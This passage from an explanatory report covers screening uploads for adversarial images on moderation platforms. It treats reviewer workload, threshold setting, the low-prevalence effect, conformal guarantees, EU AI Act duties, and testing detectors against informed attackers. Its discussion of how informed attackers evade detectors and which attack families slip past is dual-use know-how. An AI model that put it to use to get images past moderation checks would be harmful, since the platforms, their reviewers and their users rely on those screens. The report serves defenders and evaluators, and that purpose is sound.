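| Precision | 0.9% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Review time | 16.8 hours | 1.8 hours | 16.7 hours |
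| Flagged attacks that reviewers reject | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Attacks stopped, out of 100 | 72 | 48 | 15 |

When the attacks become more natural, the queue shrinks by only 60 images, but screening stops 15 attacks instead of 72. An operator who monitored only the queue's length would not notice this drop.

Reviewers also make mistakes about clean images. If they wrongly reject 1% of the clean images they see, about 100 innocent users will have a picture rejected each day under the lenient threshold, more than the 72 attacks it stops. With the strict threshold, reviewers would wrongly reject about 10 clean images and stop 48 attacks.

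Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the day's million images were adversarial, the same lenient detector would flag 9,000 of them and 9,900 clean images, for a precision of 48%. Precision measured on a test set that is half adversarial is therefore a poor estimate of precision in a real queue.

An operator can't work out the size of the queue from a detector's AUC either. The AUC describes only how well a detector ranks items, while the number of errors also depends on the threshold and on how many items are defective. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, treat the AUC as accuracy when they write that a factory-inspection detector with an AUC of 99.6% would make 200 errors a day on 50,000 images.

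### Choosing a threshold from capacity and costs

Reviewers' time sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate:

highest affordable rate = (images reviewers can inspect − adversarial images flagged) / clean images received

Two reviewers who each inspect images for four hours a day can check 4,800 at six seconds each. If about 80 of those are adversarial, the platform can flag up to 4,720 clean images a day, a false-positive rate of 0.47%. It should aim lower, because uploads arrive unevenly and some flagged images take minutes to judge. Adding a batch test at the 5% level would flag about 50,000 clean images a day and require another 83 hours of daily review. Attackers may also trigger false alarms deliberately to waste reviewers' time and make them distrust the detector. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes this risk for text moderation.

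Reviewer capacity limits how many images the platform can inspect. To decide whether a longer queue would be worth paying for, the operator also needs a cost for each kind of error. Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour, or 5 cents per inspection, and reviewers wrongly reject 1% of the clean images they inspect. If each wrong rejection costs $10 in appeals and lost goodwill, that adds an average of 10 cents per clean image inspected, so flagging a clean image costs 15 cents.

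The table applies that cost to four possible thresholds, with reviewers rejecting 80% of the attacks they see. It leaves out the few dollars spent inspecting the attacks.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Review time | Attacks stopped | Cost of flagging clean images | Cost per additional attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 1.8 hours | 48 | $150 | $3 |
| 0.3% | 75% | 5.1 hours | 60 | $450 | $25 |
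| 1% | 90% | 16.8 hours | 72 | $1,500 | $88 |
| 3% | 96% | 50.2 hours | 77 | $4,500 | $625 |

The operator should keep loosening the threshold until stopping one more attack costs more than the harm that attack would do. The best of the four rates is 0.3% if a successful attack does $50 of harm, 1% at $200, and 3% at $1,000. The two reviewers can't handle a rate of 1%, so a platform that estimates the harm at $200 has a reason to hire more reviewers.

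The best threshold also depends on what share of flagged attacks reviewers reject. If they rejected only 50%, moving from 0.3% to 1% would cost $140 per additional attack stopped instead of $88. A platform facing natural-looking attacks might therefore gain more from training its reviewers than from sending them more images.

When volume is low, it is much easier to use a threshold that flags a larger share of images. A hospital that takes 500 scans a day and flags 5% of them has only 25 to check. Each may take a radiologist several minutes, but missing an altered scan could harm a patient.

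### Asking what a picture shows and whether somebody altered it

For most moderation, the reviewer only needs to judge what the picture shows. A reviewer who recognises a nude removes it and stops the attack, even if the perturbation is invisible. At the lenient threshold, reviewers can stop only the 90 attacks that the detector flags.

Reviewers who judge content also correct ordinary classifier errors. Suppose 200 of the 9,999 clean images in the lenient queue are prohibited images that the classifier got wrong. A reviewer looking for prohibited content then has 290 images to find instead of 90, which raises their share of the queue from 0.9% to 2.9%.

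Asking whether somebody altered the picture is a poor basis for rejecting uploads on a platform where people routinely edit their photographs. But in some cases the content can't settle the matter, and only signs of alteration can help:

- **A banned person's portrait.** The reviewer doesn't know the banned faces.
- **A scan with a false or hidden sign of disease.** The altered scan may mislead the radiologist as well as the software.
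- **Pictures bought to train a classifier.** In the factory example of Gao and colleagues, a picture and its label may match perfectly even though a dishonest worker has altered the picture to damage the classifier trained on it.

Reviewers in these cases need something to compare the image with, such as an earlier photograph of the applicant or the copy stored on the scanner.

Evidence of alteration is also useful after a reviewer has rejected a picture for its content. Removing the picture is enough if the classifier missed it by accident, but if somebody altered it to get past the classifier, the reviewer also has reason to check the account's other uploads.

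An operator can build this order into the review screen. The reviewer first records what the image shows, and the software compares that answer with the classifier's label. If the two differ, the platform acts on the reviewer's answer. The reviewer looks for alteration only if the content isn't enough to decide the case or the operator wants to investigate the account. A "can't tell" option lets the reviewer pass a difficult image to a specialist instead of guessing.

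### Missing attacks because they are rare

At the lenient threshold, a reviewer working through the queue alone would see one attack in every 112 images, or about one every 11 minutes. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for an object missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When Wolfe's group later used X-ray images of luggage, the miss rate was 20% when half the bags contained a target and 46% when 2% did.

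Even experienced reviewers miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe showed expert mammogram readers the same cancers in two settings. The readers missed 30% of them during clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common, according to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that trained airport staff also miss rare targets, in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

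The effect may be worse for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of Airport Scanner, a baggage-screening game, found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Adversarial images make up 0.9% of the lenient queue, or 0.3% when they look natural, and both rates fall between 0.15% and 1%. Players may also have missed some of the rarest items because those items were unfamiliar or hard to recognise.

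People who miss rare targets may be less able to see them or less willing to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two explanations. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed, and the difference of 0.13 could be due to chance. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average. Most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of trials. Few tested rates below 1%, although the rate in a review queue may be that low.

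People in these experiments mostly searched for a small object among others. Reviewers don't have to search for a nude that fills the frame, so rarity will probably cause fewer misses when they judge content than when they look for a patch of odd texture.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items that varied gradually from one category to another. When one category became rare and people got no feedback on their answers, they began to include borderline items in it. A reviewer deciding how much editing counts as "altered" faces a similar task, and may start to reject ordinary filtered photographs as real attacks become rarer.

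The cost table assumes that reviewers reject 80% of flagged attacks however long the queue is. That rate may be lower at the lenient threshold, where attacks are rarer in the queue. With the strict threshold, reviewers stop 48 attacks at an 80% rejection rate. If the rate at the lenient threshold fell below 53%, they would stop fewer than 48 attacks and spend nine times as long on review.

Frequent false alarms may also make reviewers less accurate later. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutt and colleagues trained two groups on simulated alarms from a network security system. In one group's training set, 52% of the alarms were real threats; in the other's, 12% were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had trained with more real threats caught more of the threats in this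 set and raised fewer false alarms. New reviewers might therefore do better if they start on a training set with many attacks instead of the live queue.

### Deferring to the software

When a reviewer opens an adversarial image, the classifier may have labeled it "allowed" with high confidence even though the detector flagged it as suspicious. A reviewer who trusts the classifier will release the attack, but trusting the detector means rejecting clean images, which make up 99% of the lenient queue. Reviewers who notice that the detector is nearly always wrong may stop taking its flags seriously.

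*Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, which tested ways of displaying an aid's advice when targets were rare, notes that people do not necessarily perform better with an automated aid than without one. That doesn't show how often a reviewer would follow a wrong label, which probably depends on the reviewer's experience and the difficulty of the image.

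Even occasional deference to the classifier would let more attacks through. If reviewers who would otherwise reject 80% of flagged attacks accepted the classifier's label without question in a quarter of cases, they would reject only 60%. At the lenient threshold, they would then stop 54 attacks instead of 72.

The simplest remedy is to hide the label until the reviewer has recorded what the picture shows. The software can then reveal the label, which may still help the reviewer, since people in Zhou and Firestone's experiments could often see why a machine had chosen its label. An operator can measure the effect on its own staff by hiding the label for a random half of test images and comparing the rejection rates. Without such a trial, the case for hiding labels rests mostly on logic.

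### Remedies for missed attacks

**Planted test images** make attacks seem more common to reviewers. Airports have long used a version of this called threat image projection. According to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, software superimposes pictures of weapons on X-rays of real bags so that officers expect more threats and keep searching.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter among similar letters. In the first experiment, 10% of 250 ordinary trials contained the target. Adding 50 trials that always contained it, each followed by feedback, raised detection in the ordinary trials. In a later experiment with two possible targets, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that participants looked sooner at items resembling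 whichever target appeared most often in the added trials.

However, when every planted trial contained the same target, people became no better at finding the other target. If a platform planted only noisy images, its reviewers might therefore get no better at spotting colour attacks or images altered by a diffusion model. The planted set needs to cover every kind of attack the operator expects, and even then it offers little protection against other kinds.

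To make attacks 10% of the lenient queue, the platform would have to plant about 1,020 attack images a day, which would add 1.7 hours of review. If detection rose by the same 7.6 percentage points as in the experiment, reviewers would catch about seven more of the 90 flagged attacks. The students in the experiment searched for letters at a prevalence of 10% per target, so the gain on a real queue could be larger or smaller.

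Other evidence on frequent test targets is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried raised detection. It used short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but these bursts also raised false alarms. In the study of new airport screeners, staff searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. They did better on that set and kept some of the improvement in the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

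Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made them more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. An operator can give reviewers feedback on planted attacks without confirming every clean image they correctly release.

**Second readers** have had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which pairs of searchers reduced the effect of rarity and another in which they didn't. The benefit depends on why the first reader missed the attack. If each reader independently misses 20% of flagged attacks, both will miss 4%, and review at the lenient threshold will stop 86 attacks instead of 72. If both miss the same attacks because the images look natural, the second reader won't catch any more.

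Reading every image twice would take 34 hours a day instead of 17. If either reader can reject an image, rejections of clean images could rise from about 100 a day to about 200. Requiring both readers to agree would nearly eliminate the wrong rejections that readers make independently, but it would reduce the number of attacks stopped to 58. A platform could reserve second readings for images where a missed attack would do the most harm.

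Short shifts may plausibly help, but the evidence for them is less direct. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If attention wanders more as a shift goes on, shorter shifts should help, but the experiment doesn't show how long a shift should be. Becker and colleagues suggest using planted trials to detect when someone's performance drops and they need a break.

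Simply making people work more slowly has had disappointing results. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts, including a forced delay before each answer and live feedback on which parts of the picture a person hadn't looked at yet.

### Resetting the threshold from reviewers' decisions

A threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate last month may give 2% after a new photo filter becomes popular. The operator can use reviewers' decisions to keep the threshold up to date, but reviewers also need to label a random sample of all uploads. Flagged images all have high suspicion scores, so the clean ones among them don't represent clean images in general.

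That sample can support a guarantee on the false-positive rate through a method called conformal prediction. The operator sorts the suspicion scores of n verified clean images from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. With 9,999 clean images and α = 1%, k is 9,900. The detector flags a new image only if it scores above the 9,900th. If the new image is clean and comes from the same distribution as the sample, it is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing among the top 100.

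The guarantee holds on average over possible samples. For any one sample of this size, the actual rate will usually lie between about 0.8% and 1.2%, and a larger sample narrows that range. On the example platform, a difference of 0.2 percentage points adds or removes about 2,000 images a day, or more than three hours of work.

Reviewers could label 1,000 random uploads a day and have enough for this calculation in ten days. At the example platform's attack rate, those 10,000 uploads would contain about one adversarial image, so attacks that reviewers missed would barely affect a threshold set at 1%. Missed attacks would matter more at 0.1%, where the threshold depends on the ten highest scores.

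A cap on false alarms doesn't limit missed attacks. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that detectors with thresholds set only on normal images missed between 32% and 91% of abnormal ones when the normal images came from CIFAR-10. The abnormal images were of kinds the classifier had never learned, not adversarial ones, but a threshold set only on clean images has the same limitation for adversarial images.

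Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, propose a method that guarantees a limit on such misses. Confusingly for anyone running a screen, they call an abnormal input that passes as normal a "false positive". In the terms used for screening, their method caps the share of attacks that the detector misses, and it works as follows:

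1. At first, reviewers label every input.
2. From the abnormal inputs found so far, the software estimates what share each possible threshold would miss, and adds a safety margin for the small sample.
3. Once the estimate plus the margin is below the limit, the software stops sending inputs below that threshold to reviewers, except for a random share.
4. Each miss found in the random share counts for more. If reviewers check one in five unflagged inputs, each miss they find counts as five.
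5. As reviewers find more abnormal inputs, the margin shrinks and the software can flag fewer images.

In simulations with a limit of 5%, the method took about 1,770 inputs to find its first safe threshold when 20% of inputs were abnormal, and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Reviewers had seen about 354 abnormal inputs by that point in both cases. On the example platform, only one image in 10,000 is an attack. If reviewers again had to see about 354 attacks, they would need to label about 3.5 million images before the detector could release any by itself. The labeling would take about 5,900 hours. The real figure might be higher, because the simulations used a smaller safety margin than the one in the proof.

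Random checks of unflagged images also help little at this scale. With the lenient threshold, 10 attacks a day remain among roughly 990,000 unflagged images. Reviewers who checked 1,000 of those at random each day would find one attack about every 99 days. The method is better suited to a hospital or factory where abnormal inputs are fairly common than to a large platform.

It also depends on reviewers labeling images correctly. If they mistake natural-looking attacks for clean images, the estimate leaves out those attacks, and the software will report that it is meeting the limit when it isn't.

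The guarantee applies only while the abnormal inputs keep the same distribution, and attackers can change their inputs at will. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest basing the estimate only on recent abnormal inputs. A short window reveals a change sooner but requires a wider safety margin, so reviewers see more clean images. When the software detects a change, it can go back to sending every image to reviewers. Yamada and colleagues extend the method by retraining the detector on the abnormal inputs that reviewers find, then recalculating the threshold. They acknowledge that the miss rate can exceed the limit while the system adapts.

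Reviewers' corrections can also change the detector without retraining it. Abbas and colleagues studied a factory detector that compares each item with stored features of normal items. When an inspector marks a flagged item as normal, the software adds its features to the store. When the store started with ten verified items, these corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector with a full set of normal examples, and significantly improved results in 12 of 15 product categories. The study simulated the inspectors from the correct answers, but real reviewers would sometimes mark an attack as clean. The detector would then accept similar attacks, so a screen should confirm each correction before storing it.

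### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, and override or stop it. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

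Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err, and the article names adversarial examples. It doesn't prescribe a detector, a detection rate or a human review queue.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes on the Act's high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which may include software that helps diagnose disease from scans. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list, and the list's biometric category excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim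 to be.

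## Testing the whole system before relying on it

The AI Act sets no minimum share of attacks that a screen must catch, so operators must measure how well their own screens perform and decide whether that is enough. Published figures can't answer this because they usually describe a detector tested on research photographs without human reviewers. A test of the whole system starts with clean images, then adds attacks that were not used to build the detector, followed by attacks from someone who knows about the detector. Finally, real reviewers examine the flagged images.

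### Clean images first

The operator should set the threshold before looking at any attacks, using recent uploads from its own platform, including screenshots, filtered pictures and heavily compressed ones.

Testing the system takes three separate sets of clean images: one to fit the detector, one to choose the threshold and one to measure the false-positive rate. All of an account's uploads belong in the same set, because near-duplicates spread across sets make the detector look better on new images than it is. If the third set comes from a later week than the other two, the measurement also reflects some of the ordinary change in what people post.

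In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied images altered until people could no longer recognise them, although the classifier kept the right label. One detector seemed to withstand an informed attacker, but only when its threshold was set on the same clean images used to fit it. On new clean images, its false-positive rate was 77%, which would send about 770,000 clean images a day to reviewers on the example platform.

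*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) follows better practice by choosing its threshold before testing, based on a 2% false-positive rate on clean development images. However, half of its test images are adversarial, so its precision figures don't apply to a platform where attacks are rare.

### Attacks that were not used to build the detector

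Once the threshold is fixed, the operator adds adversarial images that fool its own classifier. These should include restricted attacks at several strengths, down to 1/255, and unrestricted attacks from every family: colour changes, filters, small distortions and diffusion models. None of these attacks should have been used to train the detector or choose its settings.

New attacks used for testing also have to be unlike the old ones. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on FGSM images. On similar attacks, such as BIM and PGD, the detector averaged 99.80% accuracy and 99.25% macro-F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate and gives both classes equal weight. On TIPIM, a less similar attack, its macro-F1 fell to 84.39%.

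Changing the classifier can affect a detector as much as changing the attack. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares five detectors trained on images that fool the network ResNet-18. One of them caught 85% of the images from an unfamiliar attack on the same network, but only 10% when the same attack was used on a different network. Another detector caught 98% of the images from the different network but also flagged about 44% of clean images, a rate calculated from the other reported figures. The paper's own detector did best overall, catching 93% and flagging about 19% of clean images. Its developers ran the comparison and may have tuned the rival detectors less carefully. Even so, an operator that replaces its classifier should repeat the whole test.

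### An attacker who knows about the detector

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods, and all ten failed against informed attackers. They recommend testing against attackers with three levels of knowledge, and Aldahdooh and colleagues use the same levels. The attacker may be unaware of the detector, may know its type and how its developers trained it, or may have the trained detector itself.

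Running these tests in order saves work. The first is a strong attack by someone unaware of the detector. If it gets through, the detector has failed and the other tests are unnecessary. If it doesn't, the operator should try an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. A detector that survives that test should also survive attackers who know less. The operator needs to test an attacker with partial knowledge only if the fully informed one succeeds, to find out how much protection secrecy provides.

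Carlini and Wagner also give advice on running and reporting these tests:

- Use the strongest known attacks. FGSM alone is too weak, and most detectors that catch it fail against stronger attacks.
- Show that an attacker who knows about the detector can't evade it.
- Report the detection rate together with the false-positive rate, preferably including the detection rate at 1% false positives.
- Test on several datasets, and never on MNIST alone.
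- Publish the code so that other people can attack the detector. The developers of seven of the ten detectors had not done so.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turns such advice into a longer checklist but calls its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every item, so testers still have to think about how this detector might fail.

An informed attack can fail because the detector is good or because the attack is poor. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) cites earlier work on warning signs of a failed evaluation. Testers can also check the attack by removing every limit on the size of the change. The attack could then, in principle, turn the picture into a clean photograph of something else, which the detector should accept. If the attack still fails, it is faulty.

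### Whether recent detectors hold up

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is somewhat better than the 2017 results, but not good enough for an operator to skip its own test. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) retested defences against adversarial patches, which are visible patterns that make software miss or misread objects. Informed attackers got past many of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained robust. The paper attributes PAD's success partly to a complex model that makes an attack hard to optimise. This is limited reassurance, because someone may later find a better way to optimise the attack.

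None of the feature-distance detectors that Borji tested withstood an informed attacker, and keeping their exact settings secret made no difference. The batch test by Zhou and colleagues kept most of its power, but the attack it faced was fairly weak.

Developers now more often include an informed attacker in their own tests. *GraphRectify* (2026) does so in its final evaluation, as does *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026). The second paper's detector also did well on four attacks absent from its training, but the main results are AUCs, not detection and false-positive rates at a fixed threshold. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

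### Counting the attacks that pass both stages

Yun and colleagues separate three results in their tests: how often an attack fools the classifier, how often the images that fool it also pass the detector, and how often both happen. A semiautomatic system adds the reviewer's decision:

share of attempts that get through = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate × rejection rate)

For this formula, the operator should measure the detection rate only on images that fool the classifier. The table shows invented results for 300 attempts with each of four attacks.

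| Attack | Fool the classifier | Flagged | Rejected by reviewers | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise attack used in training | 290 | 275 | 220 | 70 (23%) |
| New noise attack | 280 | 200 | 160 | 120 (40%) |
| Colour attack | 240 | 60 | 45 | 195 (65%) |
| Informed attacker | 210 | 30 | 24 | 186 (62%) |

The detector does worst against the informed attacker, flagging 14% of the images that fool the classifier, compared with 25% for the colour attack. But slightly more images from the colour attack get past both the classifier and the detector, because that attack fools the classifier more often. The average detection rate over all four attacks is 48%, which is of little use to the operator because an attacker can choose the method that works best.

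The test should use the reviewers who will do the job, and they should see attacks about as rarely as they would at work, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. In the lenient queue, where 0.9% of images are attacks, reviewers would have to inspect about 33,000 images to see 300 attacks. At six seconds each, that takes 56 hours, or a week for two reviewers who each work four hours a day. If half the images were attacks, the test would take an hour but would probably overstate the rejection rate.

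The easiest way to run the slow version is to mix the test images into the live queue without telling reviewers which they are. The software must keep every test image off the site, whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers reject 240 of 300 attacks, the rejection rate is 80%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. The operator should also record how many clean images reviewers wrongly reject.

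### Why surprisingly good detectors deserve suspicion

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, for restricted attacks, spotting an adversarial image is closely linked to labelling it correctly. A detector that works for changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2. Many researchers have assumed that detection is much easier than correct labelling.

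Take a clean photograph x of a robin. The combination of classifier and detector is robust on x if it accepts x and labels it "robin", and if it either rejects every altered version within distance ε or labels it "robin" too. Now suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. Tramèr's new classifier, which isn't allowed to reject anything, works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts the image, return its label.
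2. Otherwise, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of that image.

The search can always find an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. It may find a different image, x′, first. But x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂, and x̂ is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is at most ε from x. Every image within ε of x is either rejected or labelled "robin", and the detector accepted x′, so x′ must be labelled "robin".

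With a limit of 8/255, for example, a pixel value of 120 in the clean photograph might become 124 in the attacked one. The search then tries values from 120 to 128, all within 8 of the original.

Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer of the two codes.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a search within 4/255 of each value allows nine possibilities for most of them, so the number of candidate images has more than 143,000 digits. The images a neural network accepts also don't form a simple shape that would guide the search.

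The argument is still useful because the impractical classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr points to evidence that too little data, rather than too little computing power, limits robust classifiers, and he knows of no way to make them more robust through computation alone. If that is right, a claim about a detector at distance ε should be as surprising as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2. The comparison would be much weaker if someone found a way to increase robustness by using more computation.

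To make the comparison, Tramèr adds up the ways a system can fail:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + miss rate + classifier's error rate)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false-positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and came with a classifier that mislabelled 5% of clean images. Together, these figures imply that a classifier could reach at least 56% robust accuracy at half the attack distance. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance. For 12 of the 14 detectors he checked, the published results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The results for Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, for example, implied 76% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 30% for the best classifier. Most of the 14 had not been tested against an informed attacker.

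An operator can make the same check with newer figures. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's review of RobustBench correctly labels 75.28% of images attacked at 8/255. A detector reported to do much better than that at 16/255 would imply a breakthrough in classification, so the operator should first look for a mistake in the test.

The proof applies only to true distances, in which going from one image to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Patch size isn't a true distance. If two copies of a photograph each have a small patch in a different corner, each copy differs from the original by one small patch, but the copies differ from each other by two. The proof also doesn't cover unrestricted attacks, because they have no ε to halve.

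Tramèr's result also does not limit what human reviewers can do. Tramèr counts every flagged clean image as an error, but a reviewer can release it. A hospital that can check a fifth of its scans may therefore find a detector useful even if it scores badly on his measure. A reviewer who recognises what a flagged image shows also provides the robust classification that the software lacks.

### How much a test set can prove

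Suppose a detector catches all 300 adversarial images in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For more than about 30 trials with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n.

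| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With three misses in 300 trials, the measured miss rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6%. The same arithmetic applies to clean images. If a detector flags none of 100 clean uploads, its false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%. On the example platform, that would put about 30,000 clean images in the queue every day.

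The trials also have to be independent. If a tester makes 30 adversarial versions of each of ten photographs, the detector may catch all the versions of a photograph or miss them all. In the worst case, the 300 images count as only ten trials, and even if the detector caught every image, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

Even with a large independent sample, a test measures only how well the system handles attacks like those in the sample, not how well it handles an informed attacker who searches for images the detector misses.

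### Signs of an over-optimistic result

A single average can hide a detector's failures. Carlini and Wagner point out that 60% accuracy may be very useful or worthless. On a test set that is half adversarial, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms scores 60%, as does one that catches every attack but flags 80% of clean images. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) gives an example from the related problem of telling AI-generated pictures from real ones. Under an attack designed for platform conditions, a detector's accuracy fell only from 97% to 88.5%, but the share of generated pictures it passed as real rose from 5.5% to 78%.

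Test results also overstate a detector's performance when its developers used the same attack for training and testing, or adjusted the detector to each attack. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, retested AmI, a 2018 face-recognition defence that compares the network's answer with that of a modified copy relying more on features such as the eyes and nose. The original paper reported detection rates of 85% to 98%. With the default settings, Ma and Ye got 19% to 66%, and they matched the published figures only by retuning one setting for nearly every attack. Operators can't do this because they don't know which attack is coming. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem of shared attacks by using 16 set-ups in which the training and test attacks never overlapped.

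The original test of AmI also contained no clean images. Ma and Ye found that, at one setting, AmI caught all 1,320 images that fooled the classifier but also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 that the classifier got right. Those 5,385 came from failed attacks, so the rate for ordinary photographs may differ, but a detector that flags nearly everything is of little use. AmI's results changed with the operating system and the software library, which is a reason to test a detector on the machines that will run it.

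Another warning sign is an evaluation that takes its clean images from a single dataset, especially an easy one. Carlini and Wagner retested two detectors that caught at least 98% of unfamiliar images made with the C&W attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacks meant also flagging 40% of clean images. Neither dataset resembles the images people upload to a real platform.

Hand-picking attack images can make a detector look better or worse than it is. In one of Ma and Ye's runs, 4,264 attempts produced only 13 images that fooled the classifier. The detector, AmI, caught ten of them, a detection rate of 77%. A test on only the three it missed would have given a rate of zero. When Ma and Ye changed the setting and tried those three again, AmI caught them all, but with so few images, a true miss rate as high as 63% is still plausible. A report on a detector should therefore give the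 number of attempts, the number that fooled the classifier and the rule for choosing the test images.
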